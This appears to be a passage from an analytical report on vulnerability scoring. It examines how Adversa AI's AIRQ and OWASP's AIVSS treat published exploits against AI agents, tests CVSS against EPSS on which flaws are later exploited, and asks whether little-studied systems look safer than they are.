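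The floor can keep evidence of a vulnerability from changing the final score. If an agent has a base grade of 2 on every factor, its attack surface comes to 4.0, and the floor raises it to 4.8. A high-severity CVE in its tool execution would raise the calculated figure only to 4.6, so the final score would stay at 4.8.

### Blast radius, and proof of defenses

Blast radius is calculated from six more grades. Code execution and network access count for 20% each, and file access, credential access, authority to act alone, and access to deployment systems count for 15% each. The score mostly measures permissions, but evidence can also affect it. An agent that runs commands with an ordinary user's rights gets 3 out of 4 for code execution, and it gets 4 if it has administrator rights or if someone has demonstrated a way to gain them.

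The defense score adds up five kinds of controls, each worth 0 to 3 points: filtering inputs, isolating the agent's execution, controlling its actions, filtering outputs, and monitoring. The quality of the public evidence limits the points:

| Best evidence for the control | Most points it can earn |
|---|---|
| Public can verify it, for example through published tests or open code | 3 |
| Vendor documents it in technical detail | 2 |
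| Raters can only infer it from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Adversa AI contradicts itself slightly here. Detailed vendor documents are supposed to allow a score of 2, but it says elsewhere that closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls can't score above 1. The general idea is still clear from *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, Adversa AI's introduction to the scheme, in which Sergey (2026) explains that raters score the claim and the proof separately so that "a confident marketing page cannot pass for a tested control".

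AIRQ doesn't penalize an agent if nobody has published an attack on it, but it also gives no credit for defenses that nobody has documented. Raters who can only infer an agent's controls can give it at most 5 of the 15 points, however well its developers built it. The limit rises to 15 if researchers test those controls and publish good results.

### How a published exploit can improve the headline score

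A single headline score combines the three:

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

*A* is the attack surface, *B* the blast radius and *D* the defense score. A higher result is better. Adversa AI calls the result the "AI Risk Appetite" that an agent supports, roughly how much capability a company can accept given the agent's defenses.

The two agents from the earlier example show what this does with evidence. Suppose both have a base grade of 3 on all ten factors and a blast radius of 6. The unstudied agent has an attack surface of 6.00. The three published exploits against the other agent each earn a +2.0 penalty, one for external data, one for tool execution and one for configuration. Those factors have a combined weight of 37%, so the average grade rises by 0.74 to 3.74, and the attack surface rises to 7.48. (Adversa AI might not rate the unstudied agent at all, since it excludes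 agents without public security evidence.)

| Defense score of both agents | Headline score, no published exploits | Headline score, three published exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.73 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 4.97 |
| 7 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 6.94 | 7.03 |

The exploits lower the headline score slightly when the defense score is 5, as one would expect, but raise it when the defense score is 9.

The sign changes because the fraction in the formula is a weighted average of *D*/7 and 1, with weights of *A* and 5. A larger attack surface gives *D*/7 more weight, which lowers the average if *D* is 5 (*D*/7 is about 0.71) and raises it if *D* is 9 (*D*/7 is about 1.29). If *D* is 7, both numbers are 1, so the weights don't matter. The derivative of the score with respect to *A*, 5*B*(*D*/7 − 1)/(*A* + 5)², is likewise negative when *D* is below 7, zero at 7 and positive above it.

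Adversa AI intended part of this. An agent with more inputs and tools has a larger attack surface but can also do more work, and the company wanted to reward vendors who add features and defend them well. That is reasonable for the base grades. But the evidence penalties go into the same number, so they also affect the reward, even though a published exploit doesn't make an agent more useful. Calculating the reward from the base grades alone and then subtracting a penalty for exploits would fix this.

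The turning point of 7 also looks somewhat arbitrary. Adversa AI calls it the lowest score at which more controls are present than absent, but 7 is slightly less than half of 15.

An exploit that defeats a control could also lower the defense score. The rubric allows only 1 point for isolation that someone has shown how to escape, while similar isolation with no known escape can get 2. If the rater noticed that one of the three exploits had bypassed the well-defended agent's isolation and took off a point, the agent's defense score would fall from 9 to 8 and its headline score from 7.03 to 6.51, below the unstudied agent's 6.94.

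An exploit can also raise the headline score by increasing the blast radius. If an exploit shows how to gain administrator rights, the code execution grade may rise from 3 to 4, which adds 0.5 to the blast radius. For the agent with a defense score of 5, the headline score would then rise from 4.97 to 5.39, which is better than the 5.06 of the agent with no published exploits.

The quadrants that give AIRQ its name have a similar problem, because demonstrated exploits can move an agent into the one Adversa AI calls "the aspirational quadrant". Agents in this quadrant, called "Fortified Leaders", have an attack surface of at least 5 and a defense score of at least 7. A well-defended agent with a base grade of 2 on every factor doesn't qualify, since its attack surface is 4.0, or 4.8 with the floor. The same three exploits would raise its attack surface to 5.48 and make it a Fortified Leader.

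In most cases, however, published attacks barely affect AIRQ's headline score, while evidence about defenses affects it far more. In the example with a defense score of 5, three serious exploits lower the score by 0.09 points, while one extra defense point would raise the unstudied agent's score by 0.47. Even the maximum penalty on all ten factors would lower that agent's score only from 5.06 to 4.86.

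### What happened to three real agents

Adversa AI's *Cursor Agent Security Risks* rates a popular code editor whose AI agent can run commands. Five of the ten factors have the maximum adjusted grade of 5, and output processing has 4.5. Cursor scores 8.29 for attack surface, 5.88 for blast radius and 4 for defense, and the published formula combines these into a headline score of 4.31.

The profile doesn't show the base grades, but a factor can reach 5 only from a base of 3 or 4. If output processing also started at 3 and the other four factors carry no penalties (the profile cites only vendor documents for them), Cursor would have scored between 4.42 and 4.53 with no published attacks. The profile lists eight vulnerabilities and five pieces of research, and the penalties for them worsened Cursor's score by a total of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

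The vendor had fixed all eight vulnerabilities, yet the affected factors still had grades at or near the maximum. Adversa AI seems to have scored defenses more leniently. It gave Cursor's isolation 2 points even though researchers had shown how to escape it and the rubric mentions a demonstrated escape only at 1 point. Perhaps the rater gave credit for the repair. With 1 point, the headline score would have been 3.78, so this one judgment changed the score more than all the penalties combined.

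A comparison with two Microsoft products shows a bigger problem. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks* covers a general assistant, and Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* covers one that works with a company's email and documents:

| Agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defense | Headline (higher is better) | Risk label on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
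| Cursor | 8.29 | 5.88 | 4 | 4.31 | High |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 5.72 | 5.38 | 5 | 4.56 | High |
| Microsoft Copilot | 5.06 | 1.88 | 7 | 1.88 | Critical |

Microsoft Copilot has the smallest attack surface, the smallest blast radius and the best defenses of the three, but by far the worst headline score and the only "critical" label. Higher scores mean lower risk, but the formula multiplies by blast radius, so an agent that can do little damage can't get a high score. If Microsoft gave Copilot enough permissions to raise its blast radius to 6 and changed nothing else, its headline score would rise to 6.00, which is minimal risk in Adversa AI's published bands.

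Sergey argues that comparisons make sense only between agents of the same class and in the same quadrant, and these three belong to different classes. But the formula is the same for every class, so the problem could also arise within one. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a well-defended quadrant can score low, because the score measures the balance between power and protection. That balance may be useful to a company deciding how much capability to adopt. A buyer who wants to know which agent is more dangerous is better served by ignoring the headline score and reading the three component scores separately.

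### AIVSS: a flaw made worse by the agent around it

AIVSS rates how much worse the surrounding agent makes a single flaw. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and that version was still the latest in early December. The two schemes are linked, since Adversa AI describes itself as a core member of the AIVSS project.

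AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's capabilities. OWASP illustrates why with a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database and has a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could do much more harm in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

To calculate the uplift, an assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up:

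| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, high-authority tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its behavior varies a lot and the guardrails are weak |
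| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The score then takes two steps:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

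AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum of 10. The agent's capabilities determine how much of that gap the uplift could fill, and the threat multiplier adjusts the uplift for evidence of exploitation. The multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

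For an agent with a factor sum of 8 and no mitigation, the results are:

| Evidence of exploitation | Multiplier | CVSS 7.0 becomes | CVSS 3.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.00 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Proof of concept (the default) | 0.97 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Unreported | 0.50 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

The more severe flaw has 3 points of room left. The agent's capabilities could add 80% of that, or 2.4 points, but the lack of a known exploit halves the increase to 1.2. The milder flaw has 7 points of room, so the increase is 5.6 points with a known exploit and 2.8 without one.

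Unlike in AIRQ, evidence of an attack can never improve the result. It can also change the order in which a team repairs flaws. In the same agent, the mild flaw under attack scores 8.6, while the severe flaw with no known exploit scores 8.2. Putting the mild flaw first seems right if attackers are already using it to get in, but a team shouldn't rely much on such a small gap. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent, and both scores are in the "high" band.

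Evidence of an attack changes the score most for flaws with low CVSS scores in very capable agents. In OWASP's worked example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9, so the final score would be 9.9 with evidence of an attack and 9.7 with no known exploit. AIRQ's cap has a similar effect, so in both schemes evidence changes the score least for systems that already look worst.

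High capability ratings also bring the scores of different flaws closer together. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end with scores between 8.9 and 10.0. Some of the increase is probably double counting, because OWASP tells assessors to account for every system a compromised agent could reach in the CVSS score, and the ratings for tools and multi-agent connections then raise the result again for much the same reason.

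OWASP tells assessors to use a default multiplier of 0.97 when they don't know whether an exploit exists. This keeps the score close to what it would be under attack, and is nearly as cautious as the default in CVSS 4.0. An assessor who looks for an exploit and finds none can use 0.50.

That 0.50 is hard to justify given OWASP's argument for the high default. OWASP says attackers can often write an exploit for an AI agent in ordinary language, and that AI systems can turn proofs of concept or descriptions of vulnerabilities into working attacks. If a description is enough, a publicly described flaw with no known exploit is also close to an attack, so halving its uplift seems too generous.

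In the main example, mitigation affects the score more than evidence of exploitation does. Strong protections would lower the attacked flaw's score from 9.4 to 6.3, while the lack of any known exploit would lower it only to 8.2. An exploit that defeats the protections should change both the mitigation and evidence inputs. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 behind strong protections, with no reported exploit, scores 5.5. If attackers then get through and the assessor decides the protections are ineffective, it scores 9.4. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong protections as provisional and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their mitigations work.

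The factor ratings are also meant to guide repairs. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as when a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy. It warns that patching the flaw alone won't materially reduce the risk. This warning doesn't fit the formula, because once a patch removes the flaw there is nothing left to score. It may still be good advice about the agent, which could have other flaws.

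For the same reason, AIVSS can't compare the two agents in the earlier example. The first would get three scores, one for each exploited flaw, and OWASP tells users not to average them. The second has no identified flaw and would get no score. A team could invent a plausible flaw for it, as OWASP does in its own worked examples, but the score would depend on the team's guess. OWASP's examples all use the 0.97 multiplier, so an imagined attack gets almost the same uplift as one that has happened.

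## Do severity scores or exploit evidence better predict later attacks?

AIRQ and AIVSS rely on their designers' judgment for how much a published attack should change a score. For ordinary software flaws, researchers can compare scores with what attackers did later. In the most direct recent test, EPSS picked out about three times as many newly exploited flaws as CVSS in one period and one fewer than CVSS in the next. In both periods, more than half of the newly exploited flaws were on neither score's list.

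The test compares severity alone with a forecast that uses both severity and exploit evidence, not with exploit evidence alone. CVSS base scores ignore exploits, but EPSS uses a flaw's CVSS metrics along with signs of exploitation.

### A contest with a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagine a security team that can examine only 5% of new flaws. They took the CVEs that the National Vulnerability Database published from mid-March to December 2025 and from January to March 2026. They used archived data to reconstruct each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and left out withdrawn records and flaws already in KEV by then. They then selected the top 5% of flaws by each score and counted how many entered KEV in the next 180 days.

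| | 2025 cohort | Early 2026 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each score could select | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| EPSS caught | 16 | 3 |
| CVSS caught | 5 | 4 |
| Both caught | 2 | 2 |
| Neither caught | 21 | 6 |

Choosing 5% of the flaws at random would catch two of the 40 on average, so both scores beat chance in 2025, EPSS by a wide margin. The early 2026 result is very weak evidence, because the scores differ by one flaw out of 11. Of the 1,919 flaws that EPSS selected in 2025, about one in 120 later entered KEV, so by this measure nearly all the work on those flaws would be wasted.

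A team using both lists in 2025 would have examined 3,570 flaws and caught 19 of the 40. Using the top 10% by EPSS alone, 3,837 flaws, it would have caught 20, so adding the CVSS list helped no more than lengthening the EPSS list. In early 2026, however, doubling the EPSS list caught no more flaws, while doubling the CVSS list caught one more.

### The ties at 9.8

CVSS base scores range from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible values, and thousands of flaws share the same score. In version 3.1, a flaw that scores 9.8 typically lets anyone on the internet take full control of the affected software without a password or a user's help.

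In the 2025 cohort, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places on the CVSS list for the 3,743 flaws tied at exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by taking the earliest published first. This rule selected two of the six tied flaws that later entered KEV. Selecting none of the six would have given CVSS a total of three, and selecting all six would have given it nine, still fewer than EPSS's 16.

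The early 2026 result depends on how the tie in CVSS scores is broken. CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five flaws, and picking at random among the tied ones would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS's three. CVSS came out ahead because three of the four tied flaws that later entered KEV happened to be published before February 11, roughly the publication date at which the places ran out.

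EPSS produces few ties because its probabilities are much more finely graded. Only seven flaws tied at its 2025 cutoff. With CVSS, a team that included every flaw tied at the cutoff would have had to examine 3,984 flaws instead of 1,919.

The result also depends on who supplied the scores. For 63% of the 2025 flaws, the CVSS score came from a vendor or another organization outside NIST, and 18% had no usable score. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored the outside scores, CVSS caught one flaw in 2025 and none in early 2026. They used only base scores from versions 3.0 and 3.1, so their test doesn't show how CVSS would perform if analysts adjusted the scores for exploit maturity.

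### Why both scores missed 21 of 40

Martinuz and Ceravolo don't explain the 21 misses, but their figures narrow down the causes. Only nine of the 40 flaws had a CVSS score of 9.8 or more. Six had no usable CVSS score and the other 25 scored below 9.8, so no tie-break could have put those 31 on the list. Half of the 40 ranked outside even the top 10% by EPSS.

Timing probably explains some of the EPSS misses. The contest used each flaw's score from day 30, but a flaw could enter KEV as late as day 210, and EPSS scores can change a lot in that time. CVE-2025-68613, for example, had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, and CISA added it to KEV about seven weeks later. If the same jump had come on day 60, the contest would have counted the flaw as a miss, but a team that checked EPSS daily would have seen the jump.

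Waiting 30 days also excluded many of the flaws that attackers exploited fastest. By then, 92 flaws from the 2025 cohort were already in KEV, and 40 were added later. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from day 7 instead, EPSS flagged 23 of the 60 flaws listed after that day, and CVSS flagged 14.

The two scores also weren't designed to predict KEV listings. EPSS forecasts attacks on any product over the next 30 days, while KEV has narrower entry conditions. The comparison therefore counted a flaw selected by EPSS as a false positive if CISA never listed it, even if attackers had used it.

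### Four scoring systems that rarely agree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The Exploitability Index is an academic score, unrelated to Microsoft's index of the same name, that combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product. Only five flaws appeared in all four systems' top 100.

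They also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For pairs of different systems, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. That probably overstates the disagreement. Before calculating kappa, they divided each scale into equal bins, but EPSS scores are mostly close to zero and CVSS scores are mostly high. Two systems could therefore rank the flaws identically and still have a kappa near zero. Rank correlations, which avoid this problem, showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS.

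Some disagreement is reasonable, because severity and likelihood are different things. But it means a company's choice of score can largely determine what it repairs first. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) also found high disagreement among four scoring systems applied to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015.

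Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were in KEV. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600. Nine of the 13 had EPSS probabilities below 0.1, one had a probability above 0.7, and the other three had no EPSS score yet.

Koscinski and colleagues then checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time, using the scores from the start of each month before a flaw was listed. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no EPSS score before they entered KEV. Among the flaws with a score, about 26% had reached 0.5. Monthly checks would miss a score that jumped a few days before the listing.

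They conclude that EPSS underperforms as a predictor, but a cutoff of 0.5 is a harsh test for forecasts of rare events. If attackers use one in ten flaws of a certain kind, the correct forecast for each is 0.1, so even the flaws they use should score far below 0.5. A team with limited time mostly needs EPSS to rank flaws well, which this test doesn't measure. The 19.9% figure is still a good reason not to treat a low EPSS score as a sign of safety.

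### What the developers of EPSS report

The developers' own results look much better. Empirical Security, which trains EPSS and sells enterprise support for it, measures how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1.0 and a random guess about 0.025. On data from May 4, 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23%. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, and Martinuz and Ceravolo can't confirm them because they used only version 4 scores.

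An older study, Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, tested version 3 of EPSS, with FIRST and three security companies as partners. Selecting every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.1 caught 80% of the exploited flaws, and half of the selected flaws were exploited. Repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more covered 37% of the exploited flaws, while the same amount of work guided by EPSS covered 93%.

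The gap between 93% and 16 out of 40 can be explained by what each study counted. Cyentia counted any exploitation activity, including attacks on flaws that attackers have used for years. It found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. EPSS can easily identify many of these because they have long been in attack toolkits or on KEV. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed every flaw already in KEV and asked which of the new ones would be added.

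EPSS therefore seems to be very good at predicting that attackers will keep using a flaw, but only moderately good at predicting which new flaw they will start using. Forecasts for AI agents would mostly have to predict new attacks, because the products are new and few of their flaws have a long history of attacks.

### Raters disagree about severity too

Severity scores depend on human judgment, although they may seem more objective than exploit evidence because they rate facts about the flaw and not what attackers do with it. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate a few common types of flaw under version 3.1.

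They focused on three of the questions that a rater must answer. One was whether the attack comes over a network. About 60% of raters said that exploiting a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader required local access, and 40% said that it was a network attack, since the malicious file usually arrives by email. Another was whether the attack requires a user to do something. For a type of flaw in which an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, 58% said yes, because the victim has to visit the page.

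The hardest question was "scope", or whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. One participant compared people's answers to coin tosses, and raters split about 60 to 40 on all five flaws where the researchers examined scope.

These answers matter a great deal near the top of the scale. The typical 9.8 flaw described above becomes a 10.0 if the rater decides that the damage can spread, an 8.8 if a user has to do something, and an 8.4 if the attack counts as local. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 contest, a 10.0 guaranteed a place on the CVSS list, a 9.8 depended on the tie-break, and an 8.8 or 8.4 could not make the list. For example, an outside organization scored CVE-2025-68613 at 9.9, which put it on the CVSS list at day 7. NIST's analysts later scored it 8.8, and by day 30 it had dropped off.

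Individual raters were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who knew the rules in the official documents were more accurate. About 30% had never read those documents.

CVSS 4.0 replaced the scope question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to other systems, which may help. AIVSS requires version 4.0 but also asks assessors to rate ten more factors, including how opaque an agent is and how much its behavior varies. Assessors will probably disagree about these factors at least as often as Wunder and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether a PDF arrives over a network.

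### Grading a forecast with the records it learned from

All the studies that test predictions count a flaw as exploited only if someone noticed an attack, and EPSS was trained on records with the same limitation.

For example, suppose attackers use 10 out of every 100 flaws in office software and 10 out of every 100 in some specialized product. Sensors detect eight of the ten in office software but only one of the ten in the specialized product. A model trained on the sensor data will forecast 8% for office software and 1% for the specialized product, even though the true figure is 10% for both. If nothing changes, next year's sensor data will match both forecasts, so more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

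Sensors probably miss a lot of exploitation. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws never showed up in more than 0.02% of organizations, or one in 5,000. If attackers use a flaw against one organization in 5,000, a network of sensors in 1,000 randomly chosen organizations has about an 18% chance of including at least one target. Cyentia's count also leaves out flaws whose exploitation nobody observed.

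The same gap makes low scores hard to interpret. Hellsten and colleagues note that EPSS gives very low scores to flaws in equipment such as that in power substations, which they attribute to criminals having no easy way to make money from attacking it. They may be right, but the scores would also be low if few of the sensors were in substations, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

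They also describe a clearer case of circular grading in IronMiner, a scoring service from the defense company Lockheed Martin. IronMiner uses a model trained to predict whether a flaw is in KEV, and its performance is measured by the share of high-threat flaws in KEV that it correctly identifies, which is 87.3%. This shows that the score reproduces KEV fairly well, but not how well it works on exploited flaws that CISA never learned about, which are the ones a company would most want help with.

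Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison is less circular. EPSS uses KEV membership as an input, but they removed flaws that were already listed, so EPSS couldn't do well by repeating the list. Publicity could still affect both EPSS scores and KEV listings. If people watch a product closely, they will write about its flaws and publish exploits for them, which raises EPSS scores, and they will also notice attacks, which leads to KEV listings. KEV gives the date a flaw was listed, not the date it was first attacked, so some of the 16 flaws that EPSS caught may already have been under attack by day 30. For those, EPSS would have detected an attack instead of predicting one, though the warning would still be useful to a defender.

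The comparison probably favors EPSS somewhat, because EPSS learns from attack records and CVSS doesn't, yet both were graded against the same incomplete list of attacked flaws. If attackers quietly used a flaw rated 9.8 in an obscure product, the comparison didn't count it as a correct prediction for CVSS. Measuring the size of this bias would require a record of the attacks that people missed, but researchers could estimate it roughly by searching companies' logs for attacks on a random sample of unlisted flaws.

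### Does a missing exploit still mean anything if AI can write one?

A flaw may have no known exploit because it is hard to exploit or because nobody has tried. If AI systems can write exploits easily, difficulty matters less, and the lack of a known exploit is weaker evidence that a flaw is low-risk. OWASP uses this argument to justify AIVSS's high default multiplier, saying that automated exploit writing "collapses the traditional timeline between disclosure and active attack".

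AI systems can develop exploits from public information in tests. In *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information public at the time of each release.

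If attackers were doing the same on a large scale, the public record should show attacks arriving sooner. Lbath and colleagues looked for this and found big changes in what people disclose but not in how quickly attacks follow:

| | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records published, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
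| Median time from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days (2020 to 2025) | 5 days |

In each year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of the KEV entries examined were listed on or before the day the CVE record appeared, with no trend. Public exploit code came slightly later in 2026 than in earlier years, the opposite of what OWASP's argument implies.

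Figures from the security company Mandiant seem to conflict with this, but although they show a serious trend, they aren't good evidence for OWASP's explanation. Lbath and colleagues report that, by Mandiant's count, the first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but only 5 days after it in 2023. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, which means that attackers typically struck before there was a patch, so they can't have built those exploits by studying it. Most of the fall since 2018 also came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

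The KEV measurement has weaknesses too. It covers only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. For 2026 it includes only records published up to mid-July, so it would miss a change that began in the autumn. A median of two to five days also can't fall much further. If AI led attackers to use many flaws they would once have ignored, the number of attacked flaws would rise, but the median might stay the same. Lbath and colleagues say the records can't show whether defenders have kept up with the extra flaws, or whether attackers aren't yet using these systems widely or in ways the catalogs capture.

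In ordinary software, the lack of a known exploit probably still suggests that a flaw is somewhat less likely to be attacked, because attackers have to choose targets even when exploits are easy to produce. It is better evidence of low interest among attackers than of a difficult attack. Published exploits may also become less useful for predicting attacks. If anyone can produce an exploit for any flaw in an afternoon, the flaws with exploits are no longer distinctively the ones attackers want.

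EPSS has an advantage over schemes with fixed multipliers because its developers can retrain it on recent attacks. If exploit code stops predicting attacks, the retrained model will give it less weight. AIVSS's multipliers will stay the same until someone at OWASP changes them. OWASP's argument remains untested for AI agents, since Lbath and colleagues measured CVE records of every kind and most attacks on agents don't produce a CVE record. OWASP's point that people can write prompt injections in plain language is a better reason for a cautious default than the claim that attack times have collapsed.

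### From single flaws to whole AI systems

Every accuracy study described here ranks individual CVEs. None tests whether a score predicts which of two products attackers will break into, which is what someone choosing between two AI agents wants to know. No one has compared AIRQ or AIVSS scores with later attacks on the agents they rate.

AIVSS probably has the same problem with ties. Most of OWASP's worked examples score near the top of its scale, so a company with many capable agents could easily end up with a long list of "critical" flaws and no guidance about which to repair first, like a team facing 3,743 flaws scored 9.8.

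The advantage EPSS showed in 2025 is harder to transfer to AI systems. EPSS had 38,368 recorded flaws to rank and years of attack data to train on. A flaw in an AI agent often has no CVE, and without one it gets no EPSS score, however easy it is to exploit.

Someone could combine the EPSS forecasts for all of a product's recorded flaws into a single product score. If an agent had ten recorded flaws, each with a 2% chance of exploitation in the next month, the chance of at least one being exploited would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, assuming the flaws are independent. An agent with no recorded flaws would score 0%, even if it had flaws that nobody had recorded. The comparison between the two agents could therefore be wrong even if all ten forecasts were accurate.

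## Do systems that have been studied less look safer than they are?

Scores that count recorded flaws make little-studied systems look safer than they are, because an agent with no recorded flaws gets the same score whether experts have attacked it for months or nobody has tested it. The size of the error depends on how much testing the agent has had.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent contains an exploitable flaw. If the flaw exists, testers find it at a rate of 0.2 per expert-week, which means five expert-weeks of work on average. The chance that they miss an existing flaw for *t* expert-weeks is then e^(−0.2*t*). Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the flaw exists although the testers found nothing:

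P(flaw | nothing found) = 0.5 × e^(−0.2*t*) / (0.5 × e^(−0.2*t*) + 0.5)

The numerator is the chance that a flaw exists and the testers missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that there was no flaw.

| Expert-weeks of testing, nothing found | Chance of missing an existing flaw | Chance that the agent has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

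A scheme that adds zero when nobody has published an attack, such as AIRQ, treats all three agents alike. Adding zero is correct for the untested agent, because there is no new evidence and the design grade plays the same role as the starting 50%. It is a mistake for the agent that held out for ten weeks, because that agent's grade should have improved.

Adversa AI can correct some of this in the defense score, where a control with published tests can earn the full 3 points. In the earlier AIRQ example, raising two controls from 1 point to 3 would increase the headline score from 5.06 to 6.94. The company also accepts as supporting evidence AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that involves quarterly adversarial tests. But ten weeks of private testing can't raise a control to 3 points, and Sergey reports that the public can't verify 83% of the defenses claimed for the rated agents.

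The 0.12 also holds only if the testers could have found the flaw. If their methods can't detect half of all flaws, ten weeks without a finding lowers the chance of a flaw only to 0.36, and more testing with the same methods would never bring it below a third.

Comparing the two agents from the earlier example, one with three published exploits and one that nobody has studied, requires a slightly larger model. Suppose the number of flaws per agent follows a geometric distribution with a mean of three, so that about 44% of agents have one flaw or none and about 6% have ten or more. Testers find each flaw at the same rate as before, and the vendor repairs everything they find. If testers find *k* flaws in time *t*, and *q* = 1 − e^(−0.2*t*) is the chance of finding any given flaw in that time, the expected number of flaws left is 3 × (1 + *k*) × (1 − *q*) / (1 + 3*q*).

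| Expert-weeks of testing | Flaws found and repaired | Expected flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 |

Finding three flaws in an agent in two weeks is a bad sign, because it suggests a careless vendor and most of the search is still to be done. If testers needed ten weeks to find the same three, the agent is probably much safer than one nobody has studied. A buyer who sees only the published exploits can't tell which case applies.

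### The quiet months after a release

New software has a version of this problem. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. They matched these with more than 30,000 exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first disclosed flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

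For 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%, it took longer to find the first security flaw after release than to find the second after the first. The median wait for the first was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this quiet period before the first flaw the honeymoon. Ordinary bugs follow the opposite pattern, with users reporting them fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there.

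The effect is probably real but moderate. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second about half the time. In the yearly figures, it was longer 49% to 71% of the time. Versions of the same package share code, so one flaw can end several honeymoons at once, and the 700 versions amount to far fewer independent cases. The median ratios also don't quite fit together. Clark and colleagues give 1.23 for open-source software and 1.48 for closed-source, and the overall median should normally lie between those two, but it doesn't.

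The age of the flaws is better evidence that attention matters. In 77% of cases, the first flaw that people found in a new version also affected earlier versions, where it had gone unreported. Honeymoons were relatively longer when the first flaw was in new code, which fits the idea that attackers and researchers need time to learn a system. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the first discovery may make the second easier, by providing tools or showing others that the system is weak, but they didn't test these explanations.

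A simple count of flaws can be badly misleading. People found 66 flaws in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 28 in Windows XP during its own first year. Yet Vista's count seemed to show that Microsoft's new development process was working, because it was compared with the 119 flaws found in XP that same year, when XP had already been out for six years.

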